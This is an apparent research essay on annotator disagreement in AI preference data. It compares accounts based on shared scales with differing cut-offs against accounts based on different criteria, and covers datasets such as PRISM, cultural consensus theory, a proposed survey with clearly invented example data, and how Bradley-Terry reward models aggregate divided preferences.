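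Another of their models predicted a range of scores for each answer, using a normal curve with a mean and a spread. A wide spread meant annotators were likely to differ about the answer. This raised the AUROC to 0.615 for MultiPref and 0.582 for HelpSteer2, with almost the same accuracy at predicting preferences. A third type, which predicted how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 for HelpSteer2. Developers can use these models to identify divisive answers, but a wide spread could come from differences in annotators' harm limits, ideals or criteria.

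Language models used as judges can also hide disagreement. In MultiPref, the judge model picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

#### Hesitating between answers

If some disagreements are close calls, annotators may hesitate over them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot answers in blurred text that became readable only where they moved the mouse. The researchers tracked the mouse instead of people's eyes because eye tracking is hard with so many people. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

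In about 18% of trials, the annotator went back and forth between the two answers. Annotators who disagreed did this more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. De Langis and colleagues interpret going back and forth as indecision. That indecision could come from the two answers being close on a shared scale, or from the annotator being torn between criteria, for instance because one answer is warmer and the other more accurate.

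In general, however, annotators who reread part of the text agreed more often, perhaps because they were more careful. Hesitation is therefore not a simple test of which account is right, and all of these differences were modest.

The mouse movements also suggest that annotators don't always judge the same text. Annotators often skipped the end of an answer, especially if they rejected it. Two annotators who agreed tended to spend time on more of the same words than two who disagreed, though this difference was small and not statistically significant after correction. If one person stops before an error in the last paragraph and another finds it, they may choose different answers even if they use the same criteria and scale.

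### Lasting differences between people

Researchers need many choices from each person to find out whether people differ in lasting ways. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening message, usually saw four answers, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

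The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. These changes may come partly from chance and from the choice of topics, because the ranking also varied among random samples of 100 people, and participants from different regions wrote about different subjects.

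Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also found that no model was the favorite of a majority. Among representative samples of Americans, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being chosen when people saw it alongside three others. This is limited evidence that people judge by different criteria, because the best model could also win less than half the time if everyone judged in the same way but each model's answers varied in quality.

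In a survey before the conversations, participants rated the importance of different qualities from 0 to 100, which gives more direct evidence about their criteria. Most considered factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness important, with averages between 86 and 89. They differed much more on whether an AI should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. However, these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing an answer. Similarly, people's stated criteria for sports barely predict which activities they consider typical sports.

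#### Returning after two years

Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited PRISM participants back about two years later, when the participants used AI much more often. The researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that people's general wishes are stable, although agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing the same thing again.

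The experiment with four chatbots was a harder test because it checked whether people's old ratings could predict which answers they would like now. The researchers trained one chatbot on the ratings of all PRISM participants together. They trained another on the same ratings, but it also learned an adjustment for each person. If people differ in lasting ways that their old ratings reveal, they should prefer the second chatbot's answers.

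The individually adjusted chatbot scored only slightly higher than the jointly trained one. On a 100-point scale, the jointly trained chatbot scored 4.33 points higher than the original model, and the individually adjusted one scored 5.78 points higher. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without adjusting to the individual. When people ranked the chatbots after their conversations, the difference between the jointly trained and individually adjusted ones was not statistically significant.

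These results are consistent with people having a lot in common but also some lasting differences. Those differences could be larger than the small benefit from individual adjustment suggests, because the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons and the models were told to answer in no more than 50 words. Such short answers could reveal little about whether a person prefers 50 words or 300.

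#### Choices that reveal different values

Answers that are too much alike can hide other differences. To avoid this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing them answers chosen to express different values. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For many prompts, one answer emphasized tradition and religion, one was more secular, one was balanced, and one was a language model's ordinary answer. Other prompts contrasted individual freedom with physical and economic security.

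The researchers scored a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, the scores varied widely but had a single peak near the middle. This looks more like a continuous range of ideal points than two separate camps. People could agree perfectly about which answers are more religious and still choose different ones because they prefer different amounts of religion.

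Chance may account for part of the spread. If the prompts about values were evenly divided between the two contrasts, each person made only about seven choices on each. The average scores of people choosing at random among the three answers would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so about a third of them would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. A better test of lasting differences would be whether people who choose traditional answers to some prompts also do so for others.

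The researchers' new dataset, Community Alignment, makes such a test easier. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, with a median of 67 per person, and its answers are deliberately varied. When the researchers drew four answers independently from an ordinary language model, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. The share was 60% when they asked a model to write all four answers at once, with diverse values.

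In an experiment with PRISM's prompts, Zhang, Milli and colleagues replaced the human annotators with an AI judge that always favored one kind of value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, the trained models barely moved toward that value and won only about half of their comparisons with the untrained model. They won about 70% to 90% when the judge had more varied answers to the same prompts. An annotator's criteria, even if steady and unusual, may therefore barely show in a dataset whose answers hardly differ on them. The small benefit of individual adjustment in PRISM-X could be partly due to the answers people had to choose from in 2023.

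## How a color-style survey of AI outputs would work

In the World Color Survey, participants labeled a whole set of color chips and chose the best examples from it. No published study seems to have had annotators do both with AI outputs. *PluriHarms* comes closest, because every participant rated every item for harm. But the items were requests to a chatbot, not its answers, and participants do not seem to have chosen a best example, compared two items or rated an item twice.

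Its results fit both accounts. GPT-4.1, a language model, predicted a person's ratings with an average error of 0.20 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after seeing 100 of that person's own ratings, and 0.25 after seeing the panel's averages. From the person's own ratings, the model could have learned how strict they were or what they cared about.

### The replies and the tasks

A survey that could distinguish between the accounts would test one label at a time. Suppose the label is "condescending", and a user has asked a chatbot why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The researchers write a neutral reply and two sets of variations on it. Replies E1 to E4 add more and more basic explanation, until E4 tells the user what a spreadsheet is. Replies M1 to M4 mock the user more and more, until M4 says a child would have spotted the mistake. Researchers can detect that people use different criteria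 only if the replies differ in more than one quality. A full study would also need many user questions and some replies that both mock and explain.

Each person labels every reply as condescending or not, one at a time and in random order. They then see all the replies together and pick the most condescending one. Finally, they compare pairs, such as E3 and M3, and say which reply is more condescending. They repeat all three tasks a few weeks later.

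The instructions should not include examples of clear cases. PluriHarms told its raters that a question about the weather in Seattle counts as 0 and a question about how to traffic children counts as 100. Such examples make ratings easier to compare, but a survey that includes them cannot test whether people agree on those cases.

### What each account predicts

Chance affects people's answers on either account. The last column shows what to expect if chance is the only cause of disagreement and everyone has the same scale and the same cut-off.

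| Measure | Different cut-offs on one scale | Different criteria | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies a person flags | Differs between people, and the difference lasts | May or may not differ | About the same for everyone |
| Crossings | Few, and they rarely recur | Recur in the same direction | Mostly between close replies, and they rarely recur |
| Best example | The same reply, or one about equally condescending | Different replies, which people choose again | Varies as much within a person as between people |
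| Changed labels | Mostly near the person's own cut-off | Mostly near the cut-off on the person's own scale | Mostly near the common cut-off |
| Pairwise comparisons | The same winner, except in close pairs | Opposite winners, which people choose again | The same winner, except in close pairs |
| Prediction of new labels | One scale with personal cut-offs is enough | Separate scales do better | One scale and one cut-off are enough |

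The table leaves out where on the scale people disagree, because both accounts predict more disagreement about borderline items than about clear ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose labels include "hate speech" and "offensive". On 42.6% of 950 disputed posts, annotators split only between those two labels, which the paper interprets as a difference in thresholds. But annotators could also split this way if one looks for slurs and another for hostility toward a group. Crossings would help to show which explanation is right.

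### An invented survey

The following data are invented. Six people labeled the eight replies twice. "Yes" means a person flagged the reply as condescending both times, a dash means neither time, and "1st" or "2nd" means only in that session. Everyone chose the same best example both times.

| Person | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Best example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
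| Ana | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | E4 |
| Ben | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | 1st | E4 |
| Carla | 1st | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | E4 |
| Dev | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | M4 |
| Ella | – | – | – | yes | – | 2nd | yes | yes | M4 |
| Femi | – | – | – | 2nd | – | – | yes | yes | M4 |

The six people form 15 pairs, and eight of them cross in the first session. Three of the eight cross only because Carla flagged E1, and they stop crossing when she changes her mind. The other five cross on the same replies in both sessions. For example, Carla flags E3 and passes M3 each time, while Femi does the reverse. In all five, the person who flags the E reply chose E4 as the best example and the person who flags the M reply chose M4, which suggests that the two people are using different criteria.

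Strictness differs too. Ana flags five replies in each session, while Ben flags three and then two. Everything Ben flags, Ana also flags.

#### Comparing the two spreads

Each person's boundary in a row is the number of replies they flag there, averaged over the two sessions. Two people's boundaries differ by an average of 1.1 steps in the E row and 1.4 in the M row, or about 1.3 overall.

To measure how much people's best examples differ, we need the distance between E4 and M4. Suppose the two rows start from the neutral reply and run at right angles, with equal steps. The distance is then √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 steps. Nine of the 15 pairs of people chose different best examples, so the average difference across all pairs is 9 × 5.7 / 15, or 3.4 steps. By this measure, best examples vary more than boundaries, which is the opposite of what the shifted-boundary account predicts.

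The result depends on the assumed distance between E4 and M4. If they were only one step apart, the average difference between best examples would be 0.6 steps, less than the difference between boundaries. The two differences would be equal if E4 and M4 were 2.1 steps apart.

#### One group or two

A simple version of the one-group model puts the eight replies in a single order and gives each person a cut-off. Even the best order leaves five of the 48 labels from the first session unexplained. With two groups, each with its own order, the only unexplained label is Carla's "yes" to E1.

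Two orders will always fit at least as well as one, so the second session is a better test. If everyone keeps their cut-off from the first session, the two-group model gets three of the new labels wrong, while the one-group model gets between five and nine wrong, depending on which of several equally good orders the researcher picks.

Six people are too few to settle whether there are one or two groups. If 10% of labels are slips, adding a second group explains four more labels in the first session, which lowers the BIC by 17.6, where lower is better. But the second group's eight extra positions raise the BIC by 31 if every label counts as one observation, so it would favor one group. With 18 people who answered in the same patterns, the improvement would be 52.7 and the penalty 39.8, so the BIC would favor two groups.

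The labels also leave it uncertain which group Ana and Dev each belong to, because both flag so many replies that swapping the two annotators leaves the fit unchanged. Their best examples show which group each belongs to, and comparing E3 with M3 could confirm it.

### One answer key or several

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without knowing the accepted answers. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) show how to work out the accepted answers, and how well each person knows them, from the responses alone. Their method, cultural consensus theory, gives a second test of whether annotators judge in the same way.

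The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone. Person *i* knows the answer to a question with probability *D*<sub>*i*</sub>, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. On yes/no questions, two people give the same answer with probability

P(match) = *D*<sub>*i*</sub>*D*<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *D*<sub>*i*</sub>*D*<sub>*j*</sub>) / 2

so 2P(match) − 1 = *D*<sub>*i*</sub>*D*<sub>*j*</sub>. This corrected agreement is the product of the two competences. Suppose three people match on 86%, 72.5% and 70% of questions. The products are 0.72 for the first and second person, 0.45 for the first and third, and 0.40 for the second and third. The first person's competence must be √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40), or 0.9, and the other two follow as 0.8 and 0.5. The researcher can then estimate the answer key by giving more weight to the people who know more.

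With more people, there are many more pairs of people than competences, so the researcher can check whether one set of competences accounts for all the agreement. Factor analysis does this by dividing the agreement into factors, and each factor's eigenvalue shows how much it explains. If there is one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive value on the first factor.

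Romney and colleagues tried this on a general knowledge test with 41 students and 40 questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, and the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method recovered every correct answer except the one to a question about the film *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong. A shared key is therefore evidence of agreement rather than correctness.

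In Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and noncontagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so they seemed to share an answer key. When 23 people said whether each disease needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 shared a key of their own and found that they did not. A developer who finds no single key should therefore not assume that annotators form groups with their own keys, because there may be several keys or none.

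#### Two ways the test can mislead

A common rule is to accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied it to small panels of AI personas, all of which passed easily. But the rule can miss real groups. Suppose two groups have the same size and competence, and their keys agree on a share *s* of the questions. Leaving sampling error aside, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

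*s* / (1 − *s*)

If the two groups' keys agree on 80% of questions, the ratio is 4, and the rule counts the groups as one. It separates them only if their keys differ on at least a quarter of the questions.

Differences in cut-offs cause the opposite problem. Suppose Ana flags nine replies out of ten and Ben flags only one of those nine. They share a scale but match on only two replies, which gives a corrected agreement of −0.6, as if they had opposite answer keys. Romney and colleagues recommend covariance when people may lean toward one answer, because it allows for how often each person says yes. The covariance between Ana's and Ben's labels is slightly positive, so covariance is the safer choice for graded replies.

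#### Several keys and a neural network

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends the theory with a model that sorts people into groups, each with its own answer key, and estimates how many groups there are. The model also gives each person a shift, which moves all their ratings up or down like a change of cut-off, and a stretch, which describes how much they use the ends of the scale. In principle, it can therefore separate differences in strictness from differences in criteria.

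A neural network turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The model learns how each group's key depends on these numbers, so it can predict ratings of items nobody has rated. In the invented survey, it could use Dev's group's ratings of some mocking replies to predict how the group would rate a new one.

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, including how funny jokes are, how healthy foods are and how trustworthy faces look. No set was best described by a single key, and the average was about five. Some keys hardly mattered. For the apparent age of faces, the model found two keys, but nearly everyone used the same one.

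The number of keys also depends heavily on how the model treats individual habits. For ratings of leaders, the full model found six keys. It found two when everyone had the same shift, one when everyone had the same stretch, and ten when everyone had the same competence. Allowing several keys increased the share of variation predicted only from 31% to 35%. The number of groups such a model finds is weak evidence unless it stays about the same when these assumptions change.

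#### People and language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to the World Values Survey. They compared people's answers in ten countries with answers from ten language models, asking each model to answer for each country in six ways. For each topic, they estimated one answer key from the people's answers and another from the models' answers.

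On religious values in the more ethnically diverse countries, the two keys matched completely, but the first factor explained 17 percentage points more of the variation among models than among people. On economic values in the same countries, the keys matched on only 28% of questions, yet the models still agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models agreed less than people did. Language models would therefore be poor substitutes for people in a survey of disagreement, because they can understate or exaggerate it.

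The study does not count the keys within a country. Its measure of competence also ignores the sign of a person's value on the first factor, so someone who consistently gives the opposite answers to the majority could count as highly competent. Romney and colleagues instead treat negative values as an indication that people do not share a key.

### Measuring distance between texts

The 5.7 steps between E4 and M4 came from drawing the two rows at right angles, with equal steps. Nothing in the replies justifies that choice. Researchers could compare best examples with category centers in the World Color Survey because they had a way to measure distances between colors. If no such measure exists for texts, comparing the spreads may be meaningless.

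Color distances are not perfect either. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) write that perceived distance still has no generally accepted measure. In their study, eight people adjusted colors around 35 reference points until the difference was clear. The results were similar across people, except that some needed larger differences everywhere. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* reports that ordinary distances describe small color differences well but fail for large ones. For instance, a color halfway between two others may not look equally similar to both.

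Colors vary along only three dimensions, and researchers can check a proposed measure of the distance between two colors against the difference people see. Nobody knows how many dimensions a chatbot's replies vary along, and the available substitutes for such a measure all rely on their own assumptions.

#### Embeddings

The easiest substitute is to embed the replies and measure how far apart the embeddings are. This assumes that the embedding model picks up the qualities people care about. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared embeddings with people's judgments of 90 pairs of AI responses. The correlation was 0.417 for similarity of meaning and a statistically insignificant 0.140 for similarity of form. Embeddings mostly missed length and the use of lists, which affected people's judgments of form. They may also miss a change of tone that makes a helpful reply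 condescending.

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of words or images at a time and asked which pair was more similar. Twelve embedding models only partly matched their choices. If the models' distances between single words don't reliably match people's judgments, their distances between whole replies need checking too.

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) used embeddings to study differences between people. They asked 125 people to define concepts and measured how far apart the definitions were. They also used the definitions to predict each person's judgments about what a concept covers. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of about 89% set by people's own consistency. The definitions therefore contain some information about how people will judge, but much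 less than people's earlier judgments do.

#### Controlled rewrites

If researchers write graded versions of the same reply, they can count the steps between them. This assumes that each rewrite changes only the intended quality and that the steps are about equally large. PluriHarms used a language model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful. Among the 150 requests in the final set, the intended level correlated with people's ratings at 0.59. That is high enough to use the levels to produce a wide range of harm, but not to treat the step from level 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8.

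Rewriting also builds in someone's idea of the quality. If a model makes replies more condescending by adding mockery, the resulting set fits Dev's criteria but barely tests Ana's.

#### Similarity judgments

Researchers could instead ask people which of two replies is more like a third and build a map from the answers. This is closest to how Zimnicki and Rogers mapped colors, but it takes many judgments. Eight replies form 56 sets of three, and 30 replies form 4,060, so each person could judge only some of them. People must also have the same kind of similarity in mind, since two replies may be alike in tone but different in content. Marti and colleagues note that similarity judgments depend on which respects people consider.

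More basically, a single map assumes that the same distances apply to everyone, which is part of what the survey is meant to test. If Ana pays little attention to mockery, M2 and M4 may seem close together to her and far apart to Dev. Separate maps would avoid this assumption, but a step on Ana's map might not equal a step on Dev's.

Researchers lack a good way to measure the distance between replies, but this affects only the comparison of spreads. Crossings, repeated choices and predictions of new labels depend on which replies people flag or prefer. For example, researchers could ask Ana and Dev to compare E4 with M4 several times. If each keeps choosing their own best example, they disagree about which reply is more condescending, however far apart the two replies are. The spreads should therefore be a secondary measure, and researchers should report whether the result changes when they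 measure distance differently.

### How the choice of replies can decide the result

The invented survey would have given different results for the same six people if it had used other replies. With only the E replies, everyone's labels in the second session would nest, so the six would seem to differ only in strictness. If the original set had also included a reply that both mocks the user and explains what a spreadsheet is, all six would probably have picked it as the best example, and that task would not have shown their disagreement about E4 and M4.

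A researcher could also exaggerate differences in criteria by using mainly replies like E3 and M3. Choosing difficult items helps show whether a disagreement exists, but not how common it is. PluriHarms aimed to take 64% of its requests from the middle three of its eleven harm levels, which is sensible for studying disagreement. But the share of its requests that people disagree about is a poor estimate of the share among requests in general.

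The choice of items affects color research too. In *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices*, Witzel (2019) had 23 German speakers choose the best examples of eight color words from two sets of chips. The sets had the same hues and lightness but differed in which hues were more saturated. For six of the words, choices moved toward the more saturated chips, by about one chip on average. Purple and brown showed no clear change. In a survey of AI replies, any quality that makes some replies stand out could have a similar effect. If the mocking replies are also the funniest, some people may pick them because they are funny.

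The survey therefore needs a constructed set of replies that vary mockery and explanation separately, to test whether people have different criteria. It also needs a random sample of a chatbot's real replies, to measure how often those differences change a label. If the groups disagree about half of the constructed replies but only 2% of the real ones, the developer can probably use one scale for most purposes.

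#### Does "better" have a best example?

"Condescending" describes a single reply, so people can point to a clear case, as they can for "blue". It makes no sense to ask whether M1 is a good example of "better", because "better" compares two replies, and M1 may be better than M4 but worse than the neutral reply.

The nearest equivalent to asking for the best blue is to ask for the best reply to a particular question. But the survey's color board covers the full range of hues, while a set of replies contains only a few of those a chatbot could write, so someone's favorite among eight may be far from the reply they would like most. The best reply also depends on the question, whereas the same chip can be the best blue every time.

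"Better" has no cut-off either, except for ties, so pairwise comparisons lack both the best examples and the boundaries that the color analogy compares. To compare the two, researchers would have to ask about a quality that a single reply can have, such as being harmful, condescending or good enough to send.

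## Combining labels into a reward model under each account

To train a reward model, a developer has to turn many people's judgments into one set of scores. If annotators differ only in their cut-offs, this is mainly a measurement problem, and fairly simple methods can solve it. If they use different criteria, no single set of scores can match everyone's ranking of the answers, so the developer also has to decide how much weight to give each ranking.

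### With a shared scale

Suppose five outputs have harm levels from 1 to 5 on a shared scale. Five annotators have cut-offs of 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and each flags every output above their own cut-off.

| Harm level of the output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who flag it | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The shares put the outputs in the right order, although each person only said yes or no. They don't recover the distances between them. The share rises by 0.4 between levels 2 and 3, where two people have their cut-offs, but by only 0.2 between levels 3 and 4.

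A majority vote flags outputs 3, 4 and 5. The annotator with the median cut-off, 2.5, would flag the same three. The two match for any odd number of annotators on a shared scale, so a developer who uses majority votes applies the median annotator's cut-off to everyone.

#### Correcting for strictness

The shares are comparable here because all five annotators judged every output. In most datasets, different annotators judge different outputs. Suppose the annotators with cut-offs of 1.5 and 2.5 label output 2, and those with cut-offs of 3.5 and 4.5 label output 4. One annotator in each pair flags the output, so both outputs get a share of 0.5, even though output 4 is more harmful.

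If all four people had also labeled a common set of outputs, the developer could estimate their cut-offs. The same labels would then place the first output between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 3.5 and 4.5. The Berkeley hate speech researchers used a reference set of comments for this purpose.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a similar correction to ratings. The reward model gives answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), and annotator *j*'s predicted rating is

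rating = α<sub>*j*</sub> *r*(*x*) + β<sub>*j*</sub>

The offset β<sub>*j*</sub> is high for a lenient annotator and low for a strict one. The slope α<sub>*j*</sub> is large for someone who uses the whole scale and small for someone who keeps to the middle. Estimates from one person's few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each of them toward the average for all annotators. The person's own estimate gets the weight

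ω = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

where τ² is how much people really vary and *V* is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. Suppose τ² and *V* are both 100, and someone's ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average. The weight is 0.5, so the model uses an offset 10 points above average. With four times as many ratings, *V* would fall to 25, the weight would rise to 0.8 and the model would use 16 points.

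The correction reduced the typical error in predicted ratings by 8.6% for 1,394 participants in PRISM, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, and by 9.7% for the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, and that part remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so knowing how high a person generally rates helps even without any information about the answer.

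After the correction, the model still picked the answer a person preferred 68.3% of the time, because strictness cancels out in comparisons. The correction removed only about a sixth of the squared error in the ratings. The rest must come from some combination of chance, the reward model's mistakes and differences in criteria.

Demographic information is a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics. Only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

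#### Choosing the system's cut-off

Even with a perfect correction, the developer would still have to choose the system's cut-off. In the example, avoiding everything that at least one annotator would flag requires a cut-off of 1.5, while avoiding only what all five would flag requires 4.5. A homework helper for children and a research tool for crime novelists could use the same scale with different cut-offs.

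Majority voting leaves this choice to whoever recruits the annotators. If two people with cut-offs of 4.5 replaced the annotator at 1.5 and one of those at 2.5, the median cut-off would rise from 2.5 to 4.5. The system would then allow outputs 3 and 4, although their positions on the scale had not changed.

### How the majority's favorite can lose

Now suppose annotators use different criteria, and 60% rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to both B and C. But if a developer trains a Bradley–Terry model on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the model gives B the highest score. With C's score set to 0, A gets 1.24 and B gets 1.55.

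| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three shares wrong, but it predicts each answer's total wins correctly. A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons on average, and the model predicts 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2. B wins 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and the model predicts 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.4. Training produces this match because the penalty is lowest when each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer with more predicted wins must have a higher score, so the answer that wins most often overall ranks first, even if it loses to another answer head to head.

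The Borda count, a voting method, also picks a winner this way. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count whenever something missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, affects the choices. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally common pairs and a model that can give any answer any score, so a real reward model will follow the rule only approximately.

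The outcome also depends on how often the developer has annotators compare each pair of answers. If they compared A and B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs, A would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using their estimates of how strongly different groups favored each option. Comparing some options more often than others could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

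Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the majority in the example pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2.

#### Is B a fair compromise?

In favor of B, everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But rankings don't show how much people care. Both sets of scores below would produce exactly the same comparisons:

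| Who cares little about A versus B | Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| | B | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
| | C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The minority | A | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |
| | B | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| | C | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |

B is an excellent compromise if the majority cares little, but if the minority cares little, B makes the majority much worse off and gives the minority almost no benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people whose choices vary by chance. Asking annotators how much better one answer is would help, but people differ in what they call "much" better.

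Borda count can also favor a majority with little at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little reading, but a few students may lose their chance to afford college.

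In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Borda count ranks medium first, although medium has the lowest average score. This could matter for disagreements about length, such as the one over the necklace answers. But medium would win only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative.

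The overall effect may be modest too. When Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups with different ideal lengths, an ordinary reward model agreed with the average of the groups' scores in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a model trained only on labels that all three groups agreed on.

#### An even split looks like indifference

A reward model gives answers A and B equal scores if half of all annotators always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, but also if nobody cares and everyone picks at random. Whichever answer a chatbot uses will disappoint half of its users if they are divided, but nobody if they don't care.

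The developer can tell these populations apart by asking each person twice. If *p* is a person's probability of choosing A, then

variance of *p* between people = P(same person chooses A twice) − P(chooses A)²

In the divided population, this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and in the indifferent one it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct training for disagreement between people. They don't need anyone to judge the same pair twice. If the data record which judgments came from the same person, a model can learn from judgments of different pairs how a person's choices are correlated.

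### Alternatives to a single score

When annotators judge by several known qualities, the developer can train a separate score for each quality. This would suit people like Ana and Ben in the earlier harm-limit example, who agree on how helpful and harmful an answer is but accept different amounts of harm. The developer would still have to choose a harm limit, but wouldn't need a separate helpfulness ranking for each person.

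Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on labels based on different criteria can score a harmful answer above a safe one. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. However, the harmlessness model did no better than guessing when judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

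#### Predicting a range of scores

If nobody recorded which criteria annotators used, a reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer. One version gives answer *x* a mean μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a spread σ<sub>*x*</sub>, and predicts

P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, *x* wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins 64% of the time. A single pair cannot show whether a close vote comes from similar means or wide spreads, so the model has to learn this from how each kind of answer does against many others.

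Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined share revealed the mixture of criteria, even though the model was given no information about it. Random choices also widen the spread of scores, but they cannot easily explain why the combined data had a lower share than either part.

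A developer can then score each answer by the bottom of its range. When the researchers did this with another version of the model, the share of prompts for which it preferred the harmful answer fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. But this method penalizes any answer that people disagree about. It would probably lower the score of an answer that includes information about Pell Grants, because some users value that information highly and others would rather not see it.

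Padmakumar and colleagues keep a single score for each answer but make the difference between two scores reflect how divided people are. They asked a language model to judge each pair ten times, then required a larger difference in scores during training when the ten judgments agreed. To test the method, they had three people estimate how many out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The method can show that a vote is close, but it still gives everyone the same ranking.

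#### A model for each person or group

A personalized reward model can rank the same answers differently for different people. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a description of each user from a few past choices and give it to a shared model. Other methods store a separate set of weights for each person. The main difficulty is getting enough data, because a new user has made no choices and most annotators make only a few. Some methods are also slow because the reward model has to write out an evaluation before it can give a personalized score, as in *P-GenRM* (2026).

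Reward models for groups need less data from each person, but the developer has to find the groups, then train and store a model for each. Demographic groups are easy to define, but their members often disagree with one another.

#### A mixture of typical users

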